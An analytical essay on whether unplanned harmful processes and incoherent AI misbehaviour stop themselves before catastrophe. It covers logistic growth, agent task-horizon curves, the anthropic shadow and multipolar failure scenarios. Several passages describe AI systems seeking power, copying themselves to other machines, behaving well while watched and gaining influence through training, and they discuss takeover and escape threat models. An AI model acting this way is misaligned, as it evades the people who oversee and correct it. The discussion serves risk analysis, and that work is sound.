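# Whether harmful processes without a plan stop themselves: cancers, bubbles, population booms and incoherent AI

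## What a self-limiting process is, and what is being asked about AI

A self-limiting process is one whose growth produces the effects that slow or end it. Yeast in a test tube, for example, multiplies until it has used up its nutrients. Tumours, speculative bubbles, animal population booms and riots seem similar, in that they do harm without anyone planning them and eventually end. One line of reasoning is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system that misbehaves without a consistent goal would also stop itself before it did irreversible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

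An earlier version of the idea comes from medicine. In *Self-Limited Diseases*, an 1835 address to the Massachusetts Medical Society, the American physician Jacob Bigelow gave that name to illnesses that are limited by their own nature and pass through a fixed series of stages, which no treatment then available could cut short. Whooping cough, one of his examples, rose, peaked and declined over one to six months, mostly regardless of what the doctor did. By his definition, such a disease "may tend to death, or to recovery", and he suspected that some cases were "fatally self-limited", including the illnesses that killed physicians who had studied them.

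### The simplest model of a limit

Population ecologists often start from the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population size at time t, and dN/dt is how fast it is growing. The constant r is the growth rate per individual (births minus deaths) when there is plenty of room. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support indefinitely.

Without the bracket, the equation describes exponential growth. *Population Growth and Regulation*, a chapter of an open university textbook, gives the example of 1,000 bacteria that double every hour and number more than 16 billion after 24 hours. The bracket measures the share of room left. It is close to 1 when N is tiny, so growth is almost unhindered, and it falls to zero when N reaches K, so growth stops. The bracket represents the limiting feedback, in which growth slows further growth, for example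 by using up food.

Take a population that starts at 10, with r = 0.5 per day and K = 1,000. On day 0 it grows at 0.5 × 10 × (1 − 0.01), or about 5 individuals a day. The equation then gives these values:

| Day | Population | Growth per day | Population if there were no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 69 | 32 | 74 |
| 8 | 355 | 115 | 546 |
| 12 | 803 | 79 | 4,034 |
| 16 | 968 | 16 | 29,810 |
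| 20 | 996 | 2 | 220,265 |

The population grows fastest just after day 9, when it passes half of K, and then growth slows. For the first four days the limited and unlimited populations are hard to tell apart (69 against 74 by day 4), so someone watching only the early stage would learn little about whether a limit exists or where it lies.

The equation also leaves out how much damage the host can withstand. A host is whatever the process lives on and can damage, such as a body, an economy, an ecosystem or a computer network. Suppose the population consists of parasites, and their host animal dies when they number 600. They reach 600 on day 10, while still adding 120 a day, close to the maximum. The limit on their growth doesn't save the animal, because that limit is 1,000.

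Real populations change less smoothly than the logistic curve, which the textbook offers as a point of comparison and not as an adequate description of natural populations. The textbook describes wild sheep and harbour seal populations that exceed their carrying capacity for a time and then fall below it. Ecologists use "overshoot" to mean growth past a sustainable level, which happens because the limiting feedback acts late.

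### Three meanings of "it ended"

People who say that a harmful process "ended" may mean that the process has stopped, that the harm has stopped growing, or that someone has undone the harm. The first can happen without the other two. A house fire goes out when the timber is gone, but the harm may keep growing as a scorched wall falls the next day and rain comes in where the roof was. Builders may rebuild the house later, but nobody can restore a burnt manuscript that was the only copy.

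Harm is irreversible if it remains after the process that caused it has ended and nobody can repair it. Irreversible harm on the scale of the whole host is a catastrophe, and for AI the host is human civilisation.

A process can also stop growing but continue to do damage for as long as its host lasts. The population in the table settles near 1,000. If each individual does one unit of damage a day, total damage rises by nearly 1,000 units a day from the third week onward, even though growth has almost stopped.

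The question about AI is whether misbehaviour would end early enough that what remained could still be repaired.

### Running out and being stopped

A house fire may stop because it has burned all the available fuel, which is limiting feedback, or because firefighters put it out, which is an outside intervention. An outside intervention stops a process by some means other than the process using up what it needs. Medical treatment, a financial rescue and a shutdown are other examples. Ecologists make a similar distinction between causes of death. Hunger and contagion are density-dependent, meaning they generally kill a larger share of a population as it becomes denser. A forest fire is density-independent because a deer's risk of dying in it doesn't depend on how many other deer live nearby.

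The textbook reports a field study of wild donkeys in Australia that involved both a natural limit and outside intervention. A control programme had thinned the population at one site, while an undisturbed population at another lived at twice the density. From 1986 to 1987 the dense population stayed level and the thinned one grew. Mothers bore as many young at either site, but mortality near birth was about 60 per cent in the dense population and 20 per cent in the thinned one, because good food was scarce at the dense site and the mothers there were malnourished. Hunger was therefore limiting the undisturbed donkeys, and the cull had left more food for the survivors at the other site. Partial intervention from outside can weaken a natural limit rather than simply add to it.

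If somebody stopped a process, its ending is no evidence that such processes stop themselves. Bigelow contrasted measles, which ran its course, with syphilis, which as far as he knew had no limit except treatment. He also contrasted a cut through muscle, which heals in time, with a cut through a sizeable artery, which does not close without a surgeon. Patients can recover from all four, so recovery alone does not show which of them needed a doctor.

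He also saw that the evidence is hard to collect, because physicians nearly always treat grave illnesses, and the effects of the remedy then mix with those of the disease. For clear examples he had to use complaints mild enough to leave untreated, such as chickenpox. The same difficulty probably applies to AI, because people step in sooner when an episode looks more dangerous. The episodes left to run their course will therefore tend to be the harmless ones.

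### Misbehaviour with and without a goal

In coherent misalignment, an AI system consistently pursues a goal its makers did not intend. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary, immensely capable system whose job is to make paperclips. It takes over factories and then governments because controlling them lets it make more paperclips.

Incoherent misbehaviour is harmful AI behaviour that serves no goal held consistently across time, contexts or copies of the system. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI models fail, gives the example of an AI that sets out to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The meltdown serves none of the AI's goals. Calling the behaviour "incoherent" describes how the harm arose but does not imply any limit on how large it can be.

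Coherence is a matter of degree, and most systems lie somewhere between the extremes. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the word "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards some outcome without taking every effective opportunity to bring it about. Her scale runs from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. She also imagines a household robot in between, which only follows a vast list of rules like "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it shouldn't be expected to find strange new ways to tidy or to make itself more determined to tidy. By her account humans are pseudo-agents too, since pursuing a goal perfectly would take more computation than any physical thing can perform.

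The word "incoherent" also has a narrower, technical use. Hägele and colleagues measure "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. A critique of their paper, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that high error-incoherence does not show that a system lacks goals.

### Why anyone asks

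The best-known arguments for AI catastrophe are about systems with goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) sets out a leading version, which he takes from Joe Carlsmith. According to this argument, powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable to build, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Agents that share their makers' aims will be much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all control, which will be an existential catastrophe.

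The claim that AI systems will seek power relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad observes that many arguments of this type assume that AI systems have goals and optimise for them. He grants this assumption for the sake of discussion, but argues that an agent with several goals need not sacrifice all its other goals for power, just as a person who could use more money does not therefore rob a bank.

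Other authors place the same assumption near the start of the argument. Grace's outline of the basic case opens with the premise that superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) explains this term as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Hägele and colleagues add that the usual scenario needs systems that remain coherent optimisers over a long period.

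Consistency matters because a system that steadily pursues a goal has a reason to deal with whatever would stop it. It can secure its electricity supply, copy itself elsewhere, or behave well while anyone is watching. A fire has no goal, so it does nothing to get more wood when its supply runs low.

If AI systems turn out to lack consistent goals, the argument that they will be dangerous because they seek power no longer applies. They could still be dangerous for other reasons. The claim that incoherent systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe therefore needs its own support, namely a reason to think that harm without a goal stays bounded. Tumours, bubbles and population crashes may seem to provide one.

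### The inference in four steps

Set out in full, the reasoning runs:

1. Harmful processes without a plan usually exhaust themselves.
2. They usually do so before they cause irreversible harm to the whole host.
3. Incoherent AI misbehaviour is a process of this kind.
4. So incoherent AI misbehaviour would probably stop short of catastrophe.

This argument relies on a track record, and its uncertainties compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 such processes exhaust themselves, and that 80 per cent of those do so before causing irreversible harm. Then only 64 of the original 100 stop in time, even though each step usually holds.

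The evidence for premise 1 is how such processes ended, and especially what ended them. A list of famous collapses is weak evidence because people remember the dramatic cases. Counts over whole classes of cases are better, and comparisons like the one with the donkeys, where one population was left undisturbed, are best.

Testing premise 2 requires different facts. We need to know whether the limit or the damage came first, and what condition the host was in afterwards. For example, we would look at how many patients died before the disease died out, or how much of the lost output or grazing land ever came back. A process can fully support premise 1 and still count against premise 2, as the parasites did when they killed their host on day 10.

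Evidence on premise 3 has to come from AI itself, through experiments on how models fail and records of deployed systems misbehaving. It has to show both whether failures are inconsistent and whether the misbehaviour uses up something it needs, as yeast uses up its nutrients. An AI agent might exhaust its computing budget or break the machine it runs on, and either would count as limiting feedback. An operator switching the system off would be an outside intervention, however quickly it happened. Hägele and colleagues report that errors became more inconsistent the longer models reasoned and acted, but this bears only on the first question. They also note that an AI acting in the world often cannot undo its actions, so even misbehaviour that stops quickly may leave permanent damage.

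Nobody can directly test the conclusion that a catastrophe is improbable unless one happens, and the conclusion can be no stronger than its three premises. It is also narrow. It doesn't cover coherent misalignment, and it allows for a great deal of harm below the scale of civilisation, including the industrial accidents to which Hägele and colleagues compare the failures they expect.

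## The case for reassurance

The view is strongest when it rests on mechanisms, because a mechanism gives some reason to expect the next harmful process to end as earlier ones did. Its defenders can point to four mechanisms that work without anyone intending them to.

### Four ways growth can end itself

A process can use up what it feeds on, as yeast does with sugar. A speculative bubble runs out of people willing to buy at a higher price.

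A harmful process can also damage what carries it. A virus needs a living, mobile person to spread it, so an infection that kills within a day has little time to reach anyone else. According to an old theory, parasites die out before their last host does, because the surviving hosts become too scarce to infect one another. The exception is a parasite with a reservoir, a second host or store where it survives while it destroys the first host.

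A harmful process may provoke resistance that grows with it. An immune system makes more antibodies as an infection spreads, and predators gather where prey is plentiful. This mechanism best supports the reassuring view, because resistance can stop a process while most of the host is still intact.

Finally, the parts of a process can undermine it. Nobody makes investors stay in a bubble or looters stay in a riot. Each investor does best by selling just before the others, and each looter has reason to go home once he has what he came for.

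A defender can add that a process has to get past all four. If each had only an even chance of stopping it in time, independently of the others, one process in sixteen would get through. In practice the chances are probably related, because a process that grows fast enough can outrun several of the four at once.

### What a plan would add

An invading army with a competent general can protect itself in ways that a swarm of locusts can't. The general rations food, conceals his movements, punishes deserters, turns back before winter, and secures supplies in the next province before he has stripped the current one. Locusts eat in plain view until the field is bare, then go largely where the wind takes them.

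Each of the general's measures weakens one of the four mechanisms. Rationing delays depletion, secrecy delays resistance, a second source of supply makes losing the first less harmful, and discipline holds the parts together. A process without a plan does none of this deliberately, so on the reassuring view every mechanism acts on it at full strength. A similar expectation underlies some advice to land managers to wait for an invasive species' population to collapse by itself.

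A harmful process without a plan may be more certain to end, but it may also do more damage first. A general who wants to feed his army next year has a reason to spare some farms. Locusts have no such reason, so they don't slow down before the food runs out.

Natural selection can also produce much of what a plan would. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on the philosopher Maarten Boudry's site, argues that among things that copy themselves, those best at evading destruction go on to reproduce. Pests and bacteria therefore become harder to remove, although none of them intends it. So the argument that a harmful process will stop itself because it has no plan is most reliable for processes that don't copy themselves with variations.

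### Errors over a long task

In the AI version of the argument, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) would need to complete a long series of steps to seize and keep control of a country's institutions, and many of those steps would depend on earlier ones. Agents become less reliable as tasks get longer.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple account of this decline. He used data from METR, a research organisation that compares how AI agents perform on tasks, mostly in software and research, with how long people need for them. The results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. Such an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance: if it has a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. Ord took this as indirect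 evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing one fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

This would be good news for the reassuring view, but Ord has since changed his mind. Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, in which an agent's risk of failure can fall as the task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that it probably does fall. Hamilton's curve gives the chance of success as

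P = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. When k = 1, the curve is Ord's half-life model, and when k is below 1, the risk of failure declines as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Hamilton's estimates that k is 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, explains why success is less likely on longer tasks without assuming that errors accumulate. It treats a task's length like a chess opponent's rating, so a longer task is a stronger opponent. In the model's standard form, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the chance is one half.

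For an agent that completes one day's work half the time, the three formulas give:

| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | Declining risk (k = 0.7) | Length as difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 days | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| 5 days | 3% | 12% | 17% |
| 20 days | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 5% |

The formulas give fairly similar results at two days, but at twenty days, about a working month, the chance of success is one in a million under the first formula and one in 21 under the last. The argument that month-long plans are practically impossible for such an agent relies on the part of the curve with the least data.

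Zhao shows that we can't even tell from these curves whether an agent's risk rises or falls during a task. Suppose half the tasks in a test carry a 10 per cent risk of failure every hour and the other half 60 per cent. Across all tasks, 35 per cent of runs fail in the first hour, but only 25 per cent of the remaining runs fail in the second. The overall rate falls, even though no task has become safer, because many of the runs on hard tasks have already failed.

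Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. Zhao did this analysis on METR's data, and the results for five frontier models in an earlier release suggested that the risk rises within a task. But these results rest on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and in a later release the answer depended on how METR had obtained its human times.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports an accelerating risk, and finds that performance can collapse within as few as sixteen self-directed steps. Its projections are hard to interpret because they combine an average reliability of 0.61 per step with a 42 per cent chance of completing eight steps. If every step independently had that reliability, the chance would be about 2 per cent. Large differences between agents might explain the gap.

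Even the steepest of these curves would not show that a misbehaving agent stops. Failure in METR's tests means the agent did not complete the task, and an agent can keep acting long after the mistake that ruins its work. Accumulating errors limit what an agent can achieve, but not necessarily how long it runs or what it damages.

### Copies that fail to add up

A company can run thousands of copies of one model, so the weakness of a single run may not matter if the copies can combine their efforts. The reassuring view is that incoherent copies can't. Hägele and colleagues found that when they averaged several answers from a model, the inconsistent part of the error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the consistent part stayed the same.

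The same arithmetic applies to actions that push in opposite directions. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI each push some outcome by one unit. If they share a goal and all push the same way, the total is 10,000. If they have no shared goal and each picks a direction at random, most of the pushes cancel and the total is typically around 100.

This depends on the errors being unrelated. If 51 per cent of the copies lean one way and 49 per cent the other, that imbalance alone moves the outcome by 200 units, twice the typical random drift. Copies of one model have the same training and may well share such leanings. Even if the errors are unrelated, damage does not cancel, because a copy that deletes one file does not restore a file that another copy deleted.

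The copies could instead divide a long plan between them. *On economics of a s i agents*, a February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this lowers the chance of completing the plan if an agent's risk of failure is highest at the start, because every fresh agent starts at that high risk. By the formula above, with k = 0.7, one agent with a 40-hour horizon (the length of task at which it succeeds half the time) completes an 80-hour plan 32 per cent of the time. If eight such agents do ten hours each, all eight succeed only about 12 per cent of the time.

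By the post's calculation, however, cutting such a job into eight pieces roughly halves its cost if a person checks each piece, since only the failed pieces need repeating. The unsupervised agents lack a reliable check between steps. If they could check one another's work well enough, dividing the plan would help them too.

### Runs that somebody has to pay for

The same post argues that people who write about dangerous AI give too little attention to the cost of computing power. It assumed in February 2026 that the best agents had a horizon of about five hours. Such an agent completes a one-week task about 5 per cent of the time, so a customer would need about 20 attempts for each success. If a person reviews every attempt, each success costs about $37,000, compared with $6,000 for a human worker. Few businesses would pay that for long, and an agent with no paying customer would soon stop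 running.

The conclusion depends heavily on the time horizon, and the post's figure is already out of date. The post projected ten hours by September 2026, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. With a 16-hour horizon and the post's other assumptions unchanged, the agent succeeds 27 per cent of the time and the cost falls to about $7,100. That makes the agent about a fifth more expensive than the human, rather than six times as expensive.

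The post acknowledges two further limits to its argument. If computing becomes very cheap, letting agents retry may cost companies less than paying people to watch them, so supervision would weaken as the number of runs grew. Agents might also earn their own income and so no longer depend on anyone's budget. The post estimates that an agent paired with an AI checker could eventually earn $2–3 million a year, but calls such a pair "an economic nuisance, not an existential threat" unless agents become much better at staying on course.

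### Failures that people notice

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of Hägele's study, argued in a 2023 essay that incoherence is less likely than a hidden goal to come as a surprise, because an incoherent system shows its faults throughout its development. A system that pursues the wrong goal may cooperate until cooperation stops serving that goal.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI much as they have controlled earlier technologies. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, they expect its owners to shut it down at once and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so one without common sense should fail early, while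 little is at stake. They also expect agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, learned to circle endlessly and collect points without finishing the race.

Their best evidence is from self-driving cars. They argue that Uber and Cruise lost their place in the market because of poor safety, while the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead. They also give a counterexample, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. People blame these algorithms for many social harms, but researchers still dispute which harms the algorithms cause, and neither customers nor regulators have forced much correction. Erratic failures get corrected when people can trace the harm to the product.

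All of this is outside intervention. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will catch failures, not that failures will stop on their own. Their argument could be right even if incoherent misbehaviour had no natural limit.

### A seizure of power and a single accident

More errors make an AI system less likely to seize power, because a takeover needs many steps to go right, but more likely to cause an accident, which may take only one mistake. If a takeover has 20 essential steps and the system gets each right 90 per cent of the time, with no chance to retry, it completes all of them about 12 per cent of the time. If a system takes 10,000 actions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent.

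An AI takeover would also have to last. People would resist, so the agent would need to adapt its plan, hide parts of it and keep its copies working together for months. Incoherence would plausibly make all of this harder. It doesn't protect against a mistake by a system that already controls something dangerous, because the harm is done before the system would need to sustain a plan.

Hägele and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They expect AI systems sometimes to cause industrial accidents but to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently, much as Sohl-Dickstein did in 2023. They do not say that the accidents will be small. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how a single AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic loss of data. The company responsible would eventually go out of business, but they concede that it might take down civilisation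 first. They see such concentration of power as the bigger problem, and also leave open the case of an agent that escapes and copies itself.

### Who has made the argument

No published work appears to make the whole argument that unplanned processes tend to exhaust themselves and that incoherent AI will therefore stop short of catastrophe. The writers discussed above make parts of it. Ord and Zhao write about how often agents complete tasks, but draw no conclusion about catastrophe.

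The comparison with cancer comes closest to the general idea. An online essay likens superintelligence to cancer through a fable about bacteria that fear the arrival of "super-cells", which would drop every restraint on growth and devour the rest. The essay argues that ordinary cells won by organising into bodies that could detect and regulate their members, and the author hopes that human institutions can do something similar. One reader objected that cancer does not lose to normal cells but that "it loses to malthus", meaning that it outgrows its resources, as Thomas Malthus thought human populations would. Someone replied that this was true, but that bodies also catch many faulty cells before they multiply, and that medical treatment defeats some cancers.

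The exchange contains two competing explanations of why cancers end, limiting feedback and organised defence. The reader's one-line comment is about cancer and doesn't mention incoherent AI or whether the patient survives. The essay acknowledges that cancers often kill their hosts. The super-cells it describes are ruthless and efficient, so they resemble coherent misalignment more than incoherent misbehaviour.

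### What the view has to show

Defenders of this view must identify a limit that takes effect reliably, and early enough that people can still repair the damage. If the limit depends on human intervention, they must also show that people and institutions will notice the problem and act in time.

The more often the limit is needed, the more reliable it must be. Suppose that AI systems produce 10,000 episodes of incoherent misbehaviour, each of which would become a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. A limit that works in time in 99.9 per cent of cases would still allow about ten catastrophes. To have a 90 per cent chance of preventing them all, it would have to work in about 99.999 per cent of cases.

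## The case against reassurance

Someone can accept that almost every harmful process ends and still reject the reassuring view, because the ending may come too late to help or may depend on people who could fail next time. Four objections build on these points, and each has a serious reply.

### When the limit is the catastrophe

A harmful process can stop too late to prevent the damage, as when a fire burns out only after consuming all the timber in a house, or a tumour dies with its patient. If most harmful processes end this way, it would not be reassuring to learn that all of them eventually exhaust themselves.

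AI software needs electricity, so an AI failure that permanently wrecked the world's power grids would stop itself. But by then people would also have lost their water pumps, hospitals and refrigerated food.

The best reply is that a process may lose the part of its host it needs long before the whole host fails. A computer without backup power stops at once in a blackout, while most people can manage without electricity for days. An AI system that damages its own power supply would therefore probably halt while the damage was still repairable. This protection works only if the process harms something it needs. An AI failure that poisoned farmland, for example, would hurt people without slowing any computer.

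### Harm that arrives early

A harmful process can do permanent damage before it reaches its limit, even if the host survives. Suppose a faulty AI agent corrupts one record on the first day and the total doubles daily until all one million records in a system are corrupted. Staff can restore up to 100,000 of them. The damage passes that point after about 16.6 days and reaches the limit after 19.9. For more than two weeks, all the damage is repairable and its growth shows no sign of slowing. Nine-tenths of the damage then happens in about three days.

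Some harm is irreversible from the first moment. If an agent publishes a secret, stopping the agent a minute later doesn't make the secret private again.

Defenders of the reassuring view can accept all of this, because they claim only that incoherent AI will stop short of catastrophe. Civilisation is spread across many separate places and organisations, so when one company loses its records or one city loses power, others can help with repairs. Harm has to spread from one to another many times to reach all of civilisation, and each step allows more time for something to stop it. This reply is weaker where many organisations rely on the same AI system, because one fault can then affect them all at once.

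### A process that leaves its host

In an imagined town, every house fire burns itself out within hours. If each fire ignites 0.8 other houses on average, one fire leads to about five burnt houses in total. If each ignites 1.2, the spread may still die out early by luck, but otherwise it continues until too few unburnt houses are left to sustain it. Every individual fire stops itself in both cases, and the town's survival depends only on how many new fires each one starts on average.

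An AI program could spread in a similar way if it copied itself to a second computer before it crashed the first. The second computer would then be a reservoir.

Spreading would be difficult for an AI agent. It would have to find another machine, gain access to it, transfer large files and start running there, while the machine's owner tried to keep it out. An incoherent agent would fail at this more often than a coherent one. But each attempt may take little effort, and whether agents multiply depends on how many copies succeed. An agent that fails 999 times in 1,000 still leaves two successors on average if it makes 2,000 attempts.

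### Endings that somebody else caused

Suppose a town had 100 fires last year, and the fire brigade put out 70 of them while the other 30 burned out. Someone who records only that all 100 ended might conclude that fires stop on their own, but from these figures, the number that would have burned out without the brigade could be anywhere from 30 to 100. Similarly, an animal population can seem to crash naturally when people were in fact shooting or poisoning it.

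The obvious reply is that it matters little whether a harmful process stops by itself or people stop it, since a reliable fire brigade protects houses as well as a shortage of timber does. People are part of society, and they respond to danger about as regularly as an immune system responds to infection.

This is a fair reply, but it relies on people continuing to catch AI failures in time.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that "immune systems", his term for attempts to suppress AI systems that seek influence, work only while the defenders understand more than those systems do. If AI becomes too sophisticated for people to follow, the defences will have to be automated too, and may then start seeking influence themselves. He also warns that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may not prepare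 for a large one. The first argument applies mainly to systems with goals, but the lack of warning could be just as serious with incoherent systems.

### What survivors can see

The record of past processes could also mislead us because we can only look back on a history that left observers alive. If an unplanned process had ever killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Harmful processes may therefore look safer than they are.

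Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this idea for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of possible disasters that we could not find in our own past, because we would not exist if they had happened. Their simplest model has two numbers. P is the chance that a disaster happens in some period of the past, and Q is the chance that humans survive it. For people who exist today, the chance that the disaster lies in their past is

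PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In the example, the chance of an eruption, P, is 0.5, and the chance that people survive one, Q, is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have no eruption and everyone lives. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

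The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. When Q is zero, no inhabited planet has such a disaster in its past, however common the disaster is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should then have no confidence in any estimate of the risk based on history. They apply this to an argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle accelerators are safe. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with far more energy than accelerators produce, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that we would not exist to observe any other outcome.

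### Survival as evidence

The main later objection is that survival is itself evidence about the risk. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors tend to have seen unusually few disasters for the danger they faced. But long survival is also more likely where disasters are rare, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. With a long enough record, people should estimate the risk from the frequency they observe, much as they would estimate a coin's chance of landing heads.

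An example with two kinds of planet shows the cancellation. The chance of an eruption in each period is one in two on violent planets and one in 11 on quiet ones. Each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. Before seeing any evidence, we think our planet is equally likely to be either kind. We then find that people have survived 22 periods, two of which had eruptions.

| | Quiet planet | Violent planet | What the evidence favours |
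|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people survive 22 periods | 15% | 0.0002% | Quiet, by about 79,000 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly two eruptions, if people survived | 2% | 28% | Violent, by about 15 to 1 |
| Both together | | | Quiet, by about 5,000 to 1 |

Someone who looked only at the second row would conclude that the planet is probably violent. Thomas finds this error in the anthropic shadow argument and calls it a form of base-rate neglect, meaning that it ignores how likely each possibility was to begin with. The combined odds are the same as for a coin that landed heads twice in 22 tosses and whose chance of heads is either one in 11 or one in two.

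Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She studies the Earth's history and sees the same eruptions as Jack, who lives there. Only Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. But they have the same evidence about how often volcanoes erupt, so Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate.

An online critic makes a similar point with Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. If you survive the first round and have to play again, you should keep the same gun. A player who always keeps the gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who always switches has about one in 1,000. You have a reason to keep the gun only because surviving the first round is evidence that you picked the safer one.

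The dispute isn't completely settled, because Thomas's reasoning relies on a rule for matching beliefs to known chances, and he acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to apply it when an event affects how many people exist. Still, the reply seems strong enough that nobody should multiply a historical estimate by 5.5 just because we survived.

### How far the selection objection reaches

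Even if the anthropic shadow were real, it would have little bearing on tumours or bubbles. Doctors can count the patients who die, and economists can study crashes that ruined other people. Like Jill, they are outside the host and can see fatal cases as well as mild ones. Records can still have ordinary gaps, such as when an animal population dies out before any biologist has surveyed it, but better searching can reduce them.

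The objection concerns events that would have killed all observers or prevented them from evolving. Ćirković and colleagues add that the bias matters only when the risk is quite uncertain and the estimate depends mostly on the Earth's own history. Evidence from elsewhere reduces the bias. For example, astronomers can judge the risk from a passing black hole by studying our part of the galaxy, without relying on the Earth's history.

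A simpler problem for AI is that the record is short. Thomas discusses a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who used the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed to estimate the natural risk of extinction. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. AI agents have acted in the world for only a few years. If they carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, we would still have a 95 per cent chance of getting through the first five years. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore do very little to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from no risk.

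Tumours and bubbles have a long record that observers can see from outside, but AI's record is too short to provide much evidence about rare disasters. The case against reassurance therefore doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow.

### AI catastrophes without a single planner

Several writers have described how AI could cause a catastrophe that no single system planned. Their scenarios show how the reassuring view could fail, but give little indication of how likely each one is. It also matters whether a scenario lacks a goal or only a planner. In a market, for example, every baker and shopper pursues a goal even though nobody plans the price of bread.

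Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines companies that buy software to manage their staff. Those that automate less fall behind, so nearly all automate more. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities start trading with one another, until they can operate without people. They sell goods so cheaply that it is hard to prove in court that they are harming anyone. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they are too dependent on the firms to stop them. The firms then gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

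Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front. tkgilbert, a collaborator on the idea, says that a market's structure can explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms can.

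The firms in this story consistently pursue production, even though no one plans the overall process. Competition reinforces the process instead of limiting it, because faster producers replace slower ones. The shortage in the story kills people but leaves the firms running, because it affects only things that machines can do without. One critic asked why an automated firm that faithfully served its shareholders would ever use its resources against them. If it wouldn't, the outcome requires AI systems with the wrong aims as well as competition.

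*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how an existing limit could disappear. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that treats its people badly enough may face strikes and lose revenue, which gives it a reason to stop. If AI can do the work, that reason weakens, and people may lose their influence so gradually that they never get it back. Here too the institutions have goals, such as growth or security, but no one needs to have planned the outcome.

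Christiano describes a problem in which AI makes it easier to achieve what people can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, than what they want, such as a fall in actual crime. A police force might improve its figures by hiding its failures or discouraging complaints. People correct such problems at first, but the systems eventually become too complicated for them to understand. Each system pursues its target steadily, so again the process lacks only an overall planner. People's corrections come from outside the process, and nothing within it makes it stop.

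His other problem is that training may produce AI systems that seek influence, because behaving well during training is a good way to gain it. These systems are cases of coherent misalignment. In his scenario, a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack puts automated systems in conditions that their training didn't cover. Some fail, which makes the situation worse and causes more to fail. Such a chain of failures could happen even if none of the systems had goals. But Christiano says the key difference from an ordinary accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them. That leaves open whether people could recover if none of the systems had goals.

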